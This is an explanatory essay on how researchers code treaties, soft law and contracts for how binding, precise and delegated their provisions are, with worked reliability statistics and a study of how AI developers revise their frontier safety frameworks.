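# Coding precision and obligation in treaties, soft law and contracts, and its use on AI safety commitments

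## What it means to code a legal text

Coding a legal text means sorting its wording into categories under written instructions, so that researchers can count the results and compare texts. Political scientists code treaties, and economists code commercial contracts. Their schemes differ a good deal, but most record some mix of how strongly a text binds, how exactly it defines the conduct it requires, and how much authority it gives to a third party. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply similar methods to the safety commitments of companies that build advanced AI.

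How binding a clause is and how exact it is are different questions. Article 192 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a treaty, reads in full: "States have the obligation to protect and preserve the marine environment." That sentence legally binds every state that has joined the Convention, but it is very vague. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) (2024) noted in an advisory opinion on climate change that the article specifies neither the harms it covers nor how states must guard against them.

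The *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), a Cold War agreement of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, contains a clause of the opposite kind, under which states will notify one another of military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days before the start. The clause also has a rule for counting amphibious and airborne troops, and a 250-kilometre border zone for states whose territory extends beyond Europe. Another state could check most of this by counting troops and days. But notification is on "a voluntary basis", and a state that gave no notice did not break the law.

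Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) make the general point in *The Concept of Legalization* that an explicitly non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty. A coder who let exact wording raise the bindingness score would rank the Helsinki clause above Article 192, even though only Article 192 is legally binding.

### Treaties, soft law and contracts

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law. It is enforced mostly by the other parties, who can protest, suspend their own performance in some circumstances, or bring a case where a court or tribunal has jurisdiction. The Philippines brought one against China over the South China Sea, and in 2016 the arbitrators read Article 192 as a duty to take active measures to protect the marine environment and not to degrade it. No international officer enforces such an award. Abbott and colleagues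 observe that virtually no international institution meets the old test of law, which requires enforcement by a coercive sovereign, and they leave that test out of their definition.

Soft law, in the narrow sense, means commitments that are not legally binding, such as those in the Helsinki Final Act. Participants cannot sue over a breach, but they can complain or withhold their own notices in return. Many scholars use the term more widely to include commitments that are binding in form but weak in substance. Abbott and colleagues cite the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer as one example, because it is a binding treaty whose substantive commitments are mostly general or even hortatory. The wider usage suits coding better because it requires the coder to assess how soft a text is rather than infer it from the title.

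A contract is an agreement, usually between private parties, that a domestic court will enforce. If a supplier delivers late, the buyer can sue for damages, and if the supplier does not pay, state officers can seize its assets. People outside the contract generally cannot sue, even if the breach hurts them badly.

The effect of vagueness depends on who enforces the text. If a contract clause is vague, a judge can settle its meaning for the parties. If a treaty clause is vague and no tribunal has jurisdiction, each state interprets it for itself and argues with the others. Usually no one has the authority to settle the meaning of a vague soft-law commitment.

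### Rules and standards

Lawyers mark this sort of difference by calling a speed limit a rule and a duty to drive carefully a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set the content of a rule before anyone acts, whereas an adjudicator determines the content of a standard afterwards, when deciding whether a particular driver was careful.

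Rules typically cost more to create, because the drafters have to work out in advance which conduct they want. Standards cost less to write but more to use, because people must guess (or pay a lawyer to guess) how an adjudicator will treat what they are about to do, and the adjudicator must later decide how the standard applies to what they did. Suppose a rule costs *R* to draft and *r* each time someone follows or applies it, and a standard costs *S* and *s*. If *R* is greater than *S*, and *s* is greater than *r*, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of uses exceeds (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). A situation that comes up every week therefore favours a rule, while a rare and varied one favours a standard. Kaplow also concluded that where people can find out cheaply what a rule requires of them, their conduct is more likely to reflect it than to reflect a standard whose content has yet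 to be decided.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how finely a law separates kinds of behaviour from when someone supplies that detail. A rule need not be precise, nor a standard vague. One speed limit for every road is a crude rule, and a table of limits by road, weather and vehicle is a detailed one, but both are set before anyone drives. A court that applies a duty of care may likewise weigh twenty circumstances or only one. The familiar complaint that rules prohibit harmless conduct and allow harmful conduct is largely a complaint about crude rules.

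Tribunals have given the standard in Article 192 more content, though its wording has not changed since 1982. The 2016 arbitrators supplied some of that content. In 2024 ITLOS held that the duty extends to ocean warming, sea level rise and acidification, and that it may require states to restore degraded habitats, although the word "restoration" does not appear in the article. The tribunal classed the duty as one of due diligence, which means that states must make a proper effort but need not guarantee a result, and it called the level of effort "stringent". A coder who reads only the treaty will give the article the same low score for precision in 1982 and in 2024, even though a government lawyer in 2024 has much more guidance on what it requires. Coding the law as tribunals have interpreted it would capture the change, but the coder would have to read the case law as well as the text.

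### From wording to numbers

Coding a legal text starts with choosing the unit, the stretch of text that receives a single code. Using the whole document as the unit is quick but hides differences in obligation between its provisions. Within a few paragraphs of the Helsinki Final Act, states "will" give notice of large manoeuvres, "may" give notice of smaller ones, and may give notice of other troop movements "at their own discretion". Most fine-grained schemes therefore code provisions, meaning sentences, paragraphs or sub-paragraphs.

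The choice of unit can change the main result. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. It measured how many of the material changes a reader could learn about from the developer's own account of the revision. Counted commitment by commitment, the accounts did not identify 252 of 392 changes, or 64%, on a strict reading. Grouping the same changes by section gave 170 units and a rate of 49%. Both rates are correct, but the higher one applies to a reader who cares about a single commitment and the lower one to someone reading the document as a whole.

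The next step is to write a codebook, which defines the categories and sets rules for borderline cases. In Zhu's codebook, items in a list introduced by "including" fix the scope of the commitment, so dropping one is a material change, while items introduced by "for example" are only illustrations. Without such a rule, two careful readers could easily code the same change differently. First drafts of codebooks seldom cover everything. Zhu's first round of coding raised six questions that the original version had left open. The revised version included answers to them and a new category for changes that a developer had only partly announced.

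The number of categories also affects the coding. Abbott and colleagues describe the Helsinki Final Act as "moderately precise" in their text, but enter its precision as "high" in a table that allows only "high" and "low". They acknowledge that a two-value scheme makes intermediate forms difficult to depict.

Two or more coders then apply the codebook. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) requires that the coders share the same instructions and work independently, and that the units they code for the reliability test be at least roughly a random sample of the material. If coders confer as they work, their agreement is very weak evidence that the coding is reliable. The coders should also be the kind of people another team could find.

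When coders disagree, the researchers still need one code per unit. They can ask the coders to discuss the disputed cases, take a majority vote, or have an adjudicator decide. They should measure agreement first, because reconciling the codes removes the disagreements.

Aggregation turns the unit codes into a score for the document, often a simple share or average. If eight of a treaty's ten provisions are firm, its share of firm provisions is 0.8. But that score is a poor guide to the treaty if the two loose provisions contain the emission limits and the eight firm ones deal with meetings and annual reports. Weighting provisions by importance would help, but coders can disagree about the weights too. Even modest changes in the method affect the result. When Zhu classified each section by the majority of the changes within it, the section-level rate rose from 49% to 58%.

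### Measuring agreement

Hayes and Krippendorff reject the obvious measure of reliability, the percentage of units on which the coders match, as flawed in nearly all important respects. Agreement is harder with more categories, so percentages from codebooks with different numbers of categories are not comparable. Zero percent also does not mark the absence of reliability, because two people who choose between two categories by tossing coins will still match about half the time.

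Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this by comparing the disagreement that coders show with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if the codes had no relation to the units. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

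*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into 0 or 1. They match on six, so the observed disagreement, *D*ₒ, is 4/10, or 0.40. Their twenty codes are fourteen 0s and six 1s. Two codes drawn at random from those twenty would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095, which means that their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

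The same arithmetic applies to legal provisions. Suppose two coders mark twenty provisions as binding or non-binding and match on eighteen of them. Raw agreement is 90%, but alpha depends on the mix of provisions:

| Both coded binding | Both coded non-binding | Coders split | Raw agreement | *D*ₑ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 90% | 0.513 | 0.805 |
| 17 | 1 | 2 | 90% | 0.185 | 0.458 |
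| 18 | 0 | 2 | 90% | 0.097 | −0.026 |

When both coders call seventeen provisions binding and one non-binding, and disagree on two, 36 of their 40 codes are "binding". Coders who ignored the text and assigned codes at random in those proportions would disagree only about 18% of the time, so the actual disagreement rate of 10% is only somewhat better. In the bottom row, the coders never agree that a provision is non-binding, so the sample gives no evidence that they can recognise one.

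A sample with almost no non-binding provisions contains almost no evidence that the coders can tell binding provisions from non-binding ones, so a low alpha is appropriate. Some statisticians regard the low alpha as a paradox and have proposed coefficients that penalise lopsided data less. They are right that the coders may be competent and the text too uniform to show it. The practical remedy is to code more text until non-binding provisions appear often enough to test the coders.

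Lopsided data are common in real projects. At one stage of Zhu's study, fresh instances of a language model re-coded 249 rows on which earlier codings had disagreed. They matched the existing codes on 93% of judgments about whether a change was material, but alpha was 0.43 because 93% of those rows were material. This alpha does not measure the reliability of the whole dataset, since the rows were selected for being contentious. Across all 710 rows, three repeat runs of the coding agreed on materiality at 0.92 to 0.94.

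Alpha also has a version for ordered categories, which suits a scale from "must" down to "may". It treats disagreements between nearby categories as less serious than those between distant ones. Hayes and Krippendorff had five observers rate 40 newspaper articles on a four-step scale of an election challenger's chances. Treating the steps as unrelated categories gave an alpha of 0.48, and treating them as ranks gave 0.76, because most disagreements were a single step apart. Researchers should decide in the codebook whether their categories form a ranking, before they see which version gives the higher alpha.

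By convention, researchers look for an alpha of at least 0.8 and accept 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. A single value can also mislead here. In the newspaper example, the 95% interval for alpha ran from 0.71 to 0.81, and the estimated chance that the true value was below 0.8 was about 95%.

### Reliability and validity

Alpha measures a form of reliability that Hayes and Krippendorff call reproducibility, which is whether different coders with the same instructions produce the same data. Reproducibility is separate from validity, which is whether a code captures what it is supposed to capture.

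A perfectly reliable code can be invalid. If a program marks a sentence as binding whenever it contains "shall", "must" or "will", two runs will always agree, so alpha is 1. But the program wrongly marks the Helsinki clause as binding, because notification "will be given", and wrongly marks Article 192 as non-binding, because that sentence contains no modal verb. Automated scores for company filings, such as counts of hedging words, are reliable for the same reason, which does not show that they are valid.

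Coders who exercise judgment can share an error too. In Zhu's project, the three repeat runs agreed with one another at 0.86 on whether a developer had announced a change, but with Zhu's own adjudicated codes at only 0.69 to 0.71, because the runs applied the "partially announced" category far more widely. The runs' consistency did not show which reading was right. Zhu reviewed the disputed rows and, after a further blind re-coding, had revised 125 of the announcement codes, raising agreement with the runs to 0.84 to 0.85. The revisions may well have improved the data, but the earlier figures better indicate how far an independent reader would have agreed with Zhu, who made the revisions after seeing the disagreements. Zhu acknowledges that no human coded independently of the author, and that agreement among language models is evidence about the procedure.

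Poor reliability limits validity, because when two coders give the same provision different codes, at most one of them can be right. Validity also needs an outside check, and researchers can compare their codes with the judgment of experienced lawyers, the rulings of tribunals, or the parties' later conduct. Each of these checks is imperfect, because lawyers disagree among themselves, tribunals rule on only a small fraction of clauses, and conduct depends on much besides wording.

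## Obligation, precision and delegation as three separate scales

Researchers need to define "binding" before they can check whether a code for bindingness is valid. For treaties and soft law, a common starting point is the scheme that Abbott and colleagues published in 2000. They define legalization, the degree to which an arrangement has the features of law, by three properties. Obligation means that a rule or commitment legally binds states or other actors, which lets others judge their conduct by the rules, procedures and forms of argument of international law and often domestic law. Precision means that the rules unambiguously define the conduct they require, authorise or forbid. Delegation means that third parties have authority to implement and interpret the rules, settle disputes and, in some arrangements, add new rules.

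Each property varies by degree, and in principle drafters can combine any level of one with any level of the others. A US statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three, because it binds residents, sets a clear limit, and leaves courts and agencies to interpret and enforce it. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but the parties delegated almost no authority.

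### The obligation scale

When a commitment is legally binding, it falls under a body of general law that the parties did not have to write themselves. The parties must perform the commitment in good faith, even if their domestic law conflicts with it. A state that breaches it is responsible even if the breach was unintentional, and owes reparation if the breach causes injury. The injured state may respond in proportion, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions. General law also provides defences, such as necessity or a material change in conditions.

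Abbott and colleagues arrange the indicators of obligation in six steps, from strongest to weakest:

| Step | Indicator | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unconditional obligation, with wording and other signs of an intent to be legally bound | Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, Article 24: a mission's archives are inviolable at any time and anywhere |
| 2 | "Political treaty", binding in form, which states expect one another to drop if interests or circumstances change | None named |
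| 3 | Reservations, contingent obligations and escape clauses | Framework Convention on Climate Change: parties must act, but after considering their national priorities |
| 4 | Hortatory obligations | Articles of the International Monetary Fund (IMF): members must "endeavor" to adopt certain policies |
| 5 | Norms from bodies without law-making authority; recommendations and guidelines | 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development |
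| 6 | Explicit denial of any intent to be legally bound | Helsinki Final Act |

Wording is only part of the evidence that a text belongs on the top step of the obligation scale. The diplomatic convention also has the formalities of a treaty, including ratification and registration with the United Nations, whereas the Helsinki participants specified that their text was not eligible for registration there. If the parties don't indicate whether a significant agreement between states is binding, lawyers presume that it is.

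The obligation scale mixes the status of a whole instrument with the wording of individual provisions. Some steps cover conditions, escape clauses and verbs such as "endeavor", which soften particular duties inside a binding treaty, while the last two concern the document's legal standing. One text can therefore fit two steps. For example, the Rio Declaration contains duties that look unconditional, but the conference that approved it had no agreed power to make law.

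### The precision scale

The precision scale has five steps, again from high to low:

1. Determinate rules that raise only narrow issues of interpretation.
2. Rules that raise substantial but limited issues of interpretation.
3. Rules that leave broad areas of discretion.
4. Standards, which have meaning only in relation to specific situations.
5. Rules so vague that nobody can determine whether conduct complies.

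Abbott and colleagues quote many vague clauses, though they do not assign examples to particular steps. A side agreement to the North American Free Trade Agreement requires its parties to "provide for high labor standards", and commercial treaties typically require states to avoid "unreasonable" regulations. Some clauses are so general that their legal force is doubtful, and under US State Department guidance, very vague undertakings are often evidence that the parties did not mean to be bound. Precision and obligation are therefore not fully independent at the bottom of the scale.

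For a set of rules to be precise, the rules must also not contradict one another. Precise sets of rules are often long and dense, but length is poor evidence of precision because drafters can use detail to create exceptions and loopholes.

Placing standards on the fourth step fits badly with Kaplow's distinction between how detailed a law is and when someone supplies the detail. A coder who assumed that anything labelled a "standard" is vague would score a standard too low if courts had applied it for decades.

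### The delegation scale

Delegation has two sets of indicators, one for settling disputes and one for making and implementing rules. They are separate ladders, so entries in the same row of this table are not equivalent:

| Step | Dispute settlement | Rule-making and implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Courts with binding decisions, general jurisdiction, direct private access and power to supplement the rules; domestic courts also have jurisdiction | Binding regulations with central enforcement |
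| 2 | Courts with limited or consensual jurisdiction, access or authority | Binding regulations that need states' consent or allow them to opt out |
| 3 | Binding arbitration | Binding internal policies; authorising states to enforce the rules themselves |
| 4 | Non-binding arbitration | Coordination standards |
| 5 | Conciliation or mediation | Draft conventions; monitoring with publicity |
| 6 | Institutionalised bargaining | Recommendations; confidential monitoring |
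| 7 | Pure political bargaining | Normative statements |
| 8 | | A forum for negotiations |

The European Court of Justice is near the top of the first ladder. The tribunal that settles claims between the United States and Iran uses binding arbitration, and the world trade system before 1995 had what amounted to non-binding arbitration. The World Bank is an example for the second ladder. It writes its own policies on matters such as environmental assessment, and these bind a borrowing country once a loan agreement includes them. An institution may well be high on one ladder and low on the other, and Abbott and colleagues give no formula for combining them.

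Vague wording gives a court more power when the court has authority to interpret the text. During the 1998 negotiations on an international criminal court, the United States pressed for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense" because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation.

### The eight combinations

Reducing each scale to high or low gives eight combinations, which Abbott and colleagues list in roughly descending order of legalization:

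| Row | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | High | World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property; International Criminal Court |
| II | High | Low | High | Competition law of the European Economic Community (EEC) |
| III | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol; US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| IV | Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21 |
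| V | High | Low | Low | Vienna Ozone Convention |
| VI | Low | Low | High (moderate) | World Bank; High Commissioner on National Minorities |
| VII | Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act; technical standards |
| VIII | Low | Low | Low | Group of 7; spheres of influence |

EEC competition law is in row II because it combined binding but mostly imprecise treaty articles with strong courts. Article 85 of the Treaty of Rome named some forbidden conduct, such as agreements to fix prices. The drafters could not foresee every harmful practice, so they also included a general ban on agreements that distort competition. European courts then interpreted the articles, and the Community's institutions issued regulations, until the law was detailed. Similarly, the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and American courts have developed increasingly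 precise precedent on what that covers. Abbott and colleagues regard many row II arrangements as virtually equal to those in row I, because the courts can supply the precision that the drafters left out.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricts substances that deplete the ozone layer, has binding rules that are quite precise and elaborate. Its parties gave no outside body significant authority to implement them, so it belongs in row III. The 1985 Vienna Ozone Convention is also binding, but it belongs in row V because its commitments are mostly general and no independent institution supported them.

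Agenda 21, a long programme on environment and development from the 1992 Rio conference, is in row IV. It contains very detailed norms on many issues, but the governments clearly did not intend it to bind them. Relatively weak UN agencies implement it. Its delegation rating is "high" with the qualifier "moderate" because the agencies' work is administrative, and non-binding texts almost never come with judicial authority.

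The Vienna Ozone Convention shows a problem with the scheme. It scores high on obligation in this table because it is a treaty, but many of its commitments are hortatory, which puts them on the fourth of the six steps of the obligation scale. Coders would reach different answers depending on whether they scored the instrument's legal status or its provisions, and they could cite Abbott and colleagues for either choice.

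### Rules and standards, binding and non-binding

Setting delegation aside leaves four kinds of text. Suppose that several states want to limit a pollutant:

| | Precise | Imprecise |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | Binding rule: a treaty under which each party "shall cut emissions by 30% by 2035" | Binding standard: a treaty under which each party "shall take appropriate measures" |
| **Non-binding** | Non-binding rule: a declaration that states "should cut emissions by 30% by 2035" | Non-binding standard: a declaration that states "should take appropriate measures" |

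The Montreal Protocol consists largely of binding rules, while the Vienna Ozone Convention consists mostly of binding standards. Agenda 21 has many non-binding rules. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is closer to a set of non-binding standards, since it was explicitly aspirational and not very precise when the UN adopted it.

A single scale from hard to soft would blur the difference between a binding standard and a non-binding rule. A state that misses the declaration's 30% target has broken no law, though everyone can see that it missed. If a state does very little under the treaty's duty to take appropriate measures, it may well have broken the law, but someone has to decide what was appropriate, and delegation determines who. European courts could decide what the EEC's competition articles meant, whereas the parties to the Vienna Ozone Convention largely had to interpret it themselves.

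### Why obligation ranks first and precision last

Abbott and colleagues order the eight rows by giving the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. They call obligation a "peculiarly important" facet of legalization, which makes sense because the general law on breach and remedies applies only to binding commitments. They put delegation ahead of precision because interpretation by third parties is central to legal institutions. A court can also make a vague rule more precise over time.

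Abbott and colleagues give no numerical weights. Weights of 4 for obligation, 3 for delegation and 2 for precision happen to reproduce their order, with totals of 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0. But if the moderate delegation in rows IV and VI counts for half, row IV falls to 3.5, below row V, and row VI falls to 1.5, below row VII. Abbott and colleagues themselves do not think row IV is necessarily more legalized than row V, and they accept that the Helsinki Final Act in row VII might reasonably rank above the High Commissioner on National Minorities in row VI. They ask readers to treat the order as indicative, so a researcher should not use the row numbers as an eight-point score.

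Precision may also deserve more weight in some settings than in others. In most of international relations, courts are weak or absent, so the states that a vague norm is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving reading. Abbott and colleagues therefore call precision an especially significant hallmark of legalization at the international level, which is hard to reconcile with ranking it last. The two positions are compatible if precision matters more as delegation falls, but then the weights cannot be fixed.

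### Why stringency and compliance stay out

The definition deliberately leaves out whether anyone obeys the rules. If compliance raised the legalization score, researchers could not use the score to test whether legalization improves compliance, because the score would already partly measure compliance. In *Which Norms Matter?*, Legro (1997) had made a similar complaint about research on international norms, in which scholars often judged a norm's strength by the effects they wanted it to explain.

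The concept of legalization also leaves out stringency, or how much the rules demand. A binding and precise treaty can require states to do only what they already do. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 does not slow them, but an instruction to "drive slowly" will bring them down to 40 if they take it to mean ten below normal. Stringency and legalization can also change independently over time. In the international whaling regime, legalization stayed largely constant while the substance of the rules changed.

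A high score is therefore only descriptive. Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues (2000), who introduced the journal issue in which the scheme appeared, state that the definition does not treat legalization as a superior form of institution.

### Why the scales are not yet a codebook

Abbott and colleagues concede that no set of instructions can capture the whole concept behind any of the three scales. They think it is hard to compare the precision of different formulations except roughly. They also criticise John King Gamble's earlier four-point scale of "concreteness" because he did not describe the four points. If the intent to be legally bound is not explicit, coders have to infer it from context, form and negotiating history.

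A coder who reads only an institution's formal mandate can also miss some of its work. The mandate of the High Commissioner on National Minorities covered only conflict prevention, but in practice the Commissioner promoted respect for both hard and soft legal norms.

The scheme offers ordered indicators, but no codebook or test of inter-coder agreement. There is also no reason to think the steps are evenly spaced. Going from non-binding to binding arbitration is probably a bigger change than going from bargaining to mediation, and an average of step numbers would hide that. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, use a slightly finer notation in which a capital letter marks a high level, a small letter a moderate one and a dash a low one. For example, monitoring and non-binding arbitration are coded as a small *d*, and strong courts as a capital *D*.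 But Abbott and Snidal too treat their examples as illustrations and develop no formal coding criteria.

### The case for softer forms

Abbott and Snidal argue that states, firms and activists choose softer arrangements when these solve a problem better than hard law. Soft law is usually easier to agree on. It also takes less control away from governments, which matters most when the alternative is a court that can rule against them. And it lets parties with different interests compromise, since a government that rejects a binding target may still accept a voluntary one.

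They also argue that uncertainty can favor a vague or non-binding text. Parties often cannot foresee how an agreement will work out, and such a text lets them learn before they commit themselves further. Some may dislike unknown risks so much that they would prefer an incomplete agreement even if a complete one were just as easy to write. A precise agreement can also deal with uncertainty by including a renegotiation clause, which gives the parties clear duties now and a chance to change them later. The ozone agreements took another route, with a general convention in 1985 and precise limits in a separate protocol two years later.

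Hard rules can also provoke opposition. Goldstein and Martin (2000), in *Legalization, Trade Liberalization, and Domestic Politics*, argue that precise trade rules help industries foresee what they stand to lose and organise against an agreement during negotiations. Strict penalties can then prevent elected politicians from temporarily setting the rules aside during a recession. Goldstein and Martin acknowledge that the evidence was inconclusive because the WTO was only a few years old. Their argument is still a reason for coders not to treat low precision as bad drafting, since negotiators may have chosen it.

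### The objection that law is more than its form

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, object that the scheme reduces law to a few formal features, and suggest "legal bureaucratization" as a more accurate name for what it covers. The most obvious omission is customary international law, which grows out of state practice and may have no founding text for a document-coding scheme to code. For example, Canada and Norway held a human rights dialogue with China although China had not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. Finnemore and Toope think the dialogue could not have taken place without customary norms.

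They also question why precision and delegation should define legalization. States often settle maritime boundaries on the basis of "equity", a very imprecise norm with a strong record of influence and compliance. Outside Europe, human rights law operates without compulsory courts. The properties can also work against one another. Detailed and inflexible rules may drive states away from an agreement, and a court may resolve a dispute with another imprecise standard. In 1969 the International Court of Justice held that states should divide the North Sea continental shelf equitably, taking account of all the circumstances, and that standard has shaped later negotiations and rulings.

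Abbott and colleagues define obligation by the norms, procedures and discourse of the legal system that it brings into play. Finnemore and Toope's most serious criticism is that this definition is circular, because it lists the effects of obligation without explaining how a commitment comes to produce them. They attribute obligation to legitimacy, arguing that people feel bound by law when it is clear, public, stable and possible to obey, when officials act in line with it, and when those subject to it helped make it. Many of these criteria come from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller. On this view, a treaty could be fully binding in form and still create little sense of obligation.

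Finnemore and Toope extend the criticism to Abbott and Snidal's account of soft law. They argue that soft law is still taking shape, partly through how states treat it, and is not a finished product that states choose for strategic reasons.

The editors of the journal issue replied that criticising other people's concepts is much easier than developing and applying new ones. The reply has some force, since Finnemore and Toope propose no scale of legitimacy that a coder could use. But Abbott and colleagues had already given a better defence in the original article. They offer only a working definition and do not try to say what law is. They assume that states accept the international legal system, and ask only whether states accept a particular rule as legally binding within it.

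That answer works well for description, because a coder can establish that a treaty is binding without knowing why governments feel bound by it. It is much weaker for predicting conduct, where the sense of obligation may matter more than the legal form. Coders could score some of Fuller's criteria, such as clarity or the absence of retroactive duties, from a text. But his criterion that officials act in line with the rules is partly about compliance, and including it in the score would bring back the circularity that Abbott and colleagues avoided by leaving compliance out.

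## Coding obligation: legal status and the strength of each provision

Researchers can avoid conflicting obligation scores for a text like the Vienna Ozone Convention by coding the instrument and its provisions separately. The code for the instrument records whether its authors intended it to bind them legally, and the code for each provision records how strong a commitment the wording makes.

### One verb in the Paris Agreement

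The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change shows how the strength of a provision can change while the treaty's legal status stays the same. On the last day of negotiations, the French presidency circulated a final text of Article 4.4 in which developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" continue to increase their efforts. The US Secretary of State, John Kerry, told the French that the United States could not accept "shall". A legal duty to adopt an emissions target would probably have needed the Senate's consent, which was very unlikely. Earlier drafts had used "should", so the organisers treated "shall" as a drafting error. A UN official read out the correction in a list of minor ones, and the conference adopted the agreement shortly afterwards.

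The agreement was a treaty with either verb, because it has clauses on ratification and entry into force, and Article 4.2 still requires each party to "prepare, communicate and maintain" a series of national climate plans. The correction therefore changes the code of one provision from mandatory to recommended and leaves the instrument's code unchanged.

The difference would barely change an average across the whole text, but that provision mattered a great deal to the United States, which joined in 2016 by executive action, without a Senate vote.

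### Evidence of an intent to be bound

Whether an agreement between states is legally binding depends on what the participants intended. Sometimes they state their intention in the text. If they don't, lawyers have to infer it from other evidence, which Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, sets out in detail. Mathias Forteau leads work on the subject at the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. The main indicators are these:

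| Evidence | What suggests a binding agreement | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "Shall", "agree", "undertake" | Governments use the same verb differently |
| Title | "Treaty", "convention" | Courts have found that some memorandums of understanding are treaties |
| Final clauses | Provisions on entry into force or dispute settlement | Some binding agreements provide only for consultation between the parties |
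| Ratification | The parties exchange instruments of ratification | Some treaties take effect on signature |
| Registration | A party registers the text with the United Nations | Registration does not turn a text into a treaty |
| Signatories | Heads of state, or officials with formal authority to bind the state | Officials without that formal authority can sometimes bind the state too |
| Later conduct | The parties act as though they have a duty | They may have other reasons for acting that way |

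When deciding whether a document is binding, courts give most weight to its terms and the circumstances in which the parties drew it up. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the minutes of a 1990 meeting involving Qatar and Bahrain were binding because they listed commitments and did not merely summarise a discussion. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that minutes Bangladesh and Burma signed in 1974 were not binding, because they recorded only a conditional understanding and the head of the Burmese delegation had no authority to bind the country.

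The ICJ found that a memorandum of understanding between Somalia and Kenya was a treaty, so a coder who relied on titles would have misclassified it. The memorandum had a clause on entry into force, and the two ministers who signed it were "duly authorized" to do so. Kenya registered it with the United Nations, and Somalia did not protest for almost five years. The memorandum did not require ratification, so a coder who looked only for ratification would also have misclassified it.

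Registration is useful evidence of what at least one party believed about a document's legal status, and researchers can look it up in a database. But it is a poor substitute for reading the text, because the UN Secretariat does not rule on a document's status when registering it, and in the Qatar case the ICJ held that late registration did not make the minutes any less binding.

Repeating a political statement does not make it binding. In the South China Sea case, China argued that a series of bilateral statements reinforced one another and so created a legal agreement to settle the dispute by negotiation, but the arbitrators rejected this argument. A coder who finds the same aspiration in five communiqués should record five non-binding commitments.

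### The International Law Commission's project

The Commission added non-legally binding international agreements to its programme of work in 2023. Forteau's *First report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2024) described the aim as clarifying their nature and possible legal effects without restricting how states use them. A UN funding crisis shortened the 2025 session, so the Commission did not debate the second report in full until 2026. It then provisionally adopted five draft conclusions, the last two of which cover how to distinguish binding from non-binding agreements.

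Under draft conclusion 4, whether an agreement is legally binding depends on whether the participants intended it to be. If they have not stated their intention expressly, the evidence must be assessed "as a whole" and case by case.

Draft conclusion 5 covers agreements that expressly deny binding force. Forteau had proposed that an express statement by all the parties, affirming or denying binding force, should be "sufficient" to identify their intention. The Commission narrowed the rule to denials in the agreement itself and changed the wording to "normally sufficient". Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, explained on behalf of the drafting committee that other provisions might contradict the denial. For instance, a text could deny that it is binding but contain a dispute settlement clause.

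Santalova, an assistant to the Commission's Russian member, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that the members disagreed about whether a denial creates a presumption that the agreement is non-binding. Some thought it did, while others thought a presumption would conflict with weighing the evidence as a whole. The members also stressed that the lack of a denial does not show that an agreement is binding. A coder who relied only on denial clauses would therefore classify most texts that contain one correctly but learn very little about the rest.

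The Commission had not adopted any indicators by the end of its 2026 session. Draft conclusion 4 has a blank where the references to them will go. Forteau is due to propose them in 2027 as a non-exhaustive list. He held them back in 2025, partly to collect more evidence of national practice.

Even a finished list is unlikely to work as a scoring formula, since the Commission wants lawyers to weigh the evidence as a whole. Researchers can make their judgments easier to check by recording each indicator in its own column and the overall status in another. Two coders who disagree about status can then see whether they read a clause differently or gave it different weight. Forteau reports that Switzerland already ranks its five main criteria in order of importance. Swiss officials still find some texts hard to classify, such as those that use legal language throughout but include a statement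 that they are not binding.

Coders should give each part of a document its own status when some parts are binding and others are not. Santalova describes two codes of conduct on maritime security, one adopted in Yaoundé and the other an amendment made in Jeddah, that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. Forteau took the view in his third report that a binding provision turns the agreement into a treaty, though he later said that the commentary would deal with such exceptional cases. Conversely, a 2024 security agreement between the United States and Ukraine is binding but has an annex that creates no legal rights or obligations.

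### Ten human rights treaties, provision by provision

After establishing that a text is a treaty, coders still need to determine how much its individual clauses require. In *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter for Ratification?*, Mulesky, Sandholtz and Zvobgo (2024) measured this for the ten core global human rights treaties. All ten are binding, so any differences between their scores come from the provisions.

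The researchers first divided each treaty into the smallest units available. Article 11 of the Convention against Torture has only one paragraph, so the whole article is a unit. Most articles have several paragraphs, and where a paragraph has sub-paragraphs, each sub-paragraph is a separate unit. Two people coded the text independently under detailed instructions, and the principal investigator settled their disagreements.

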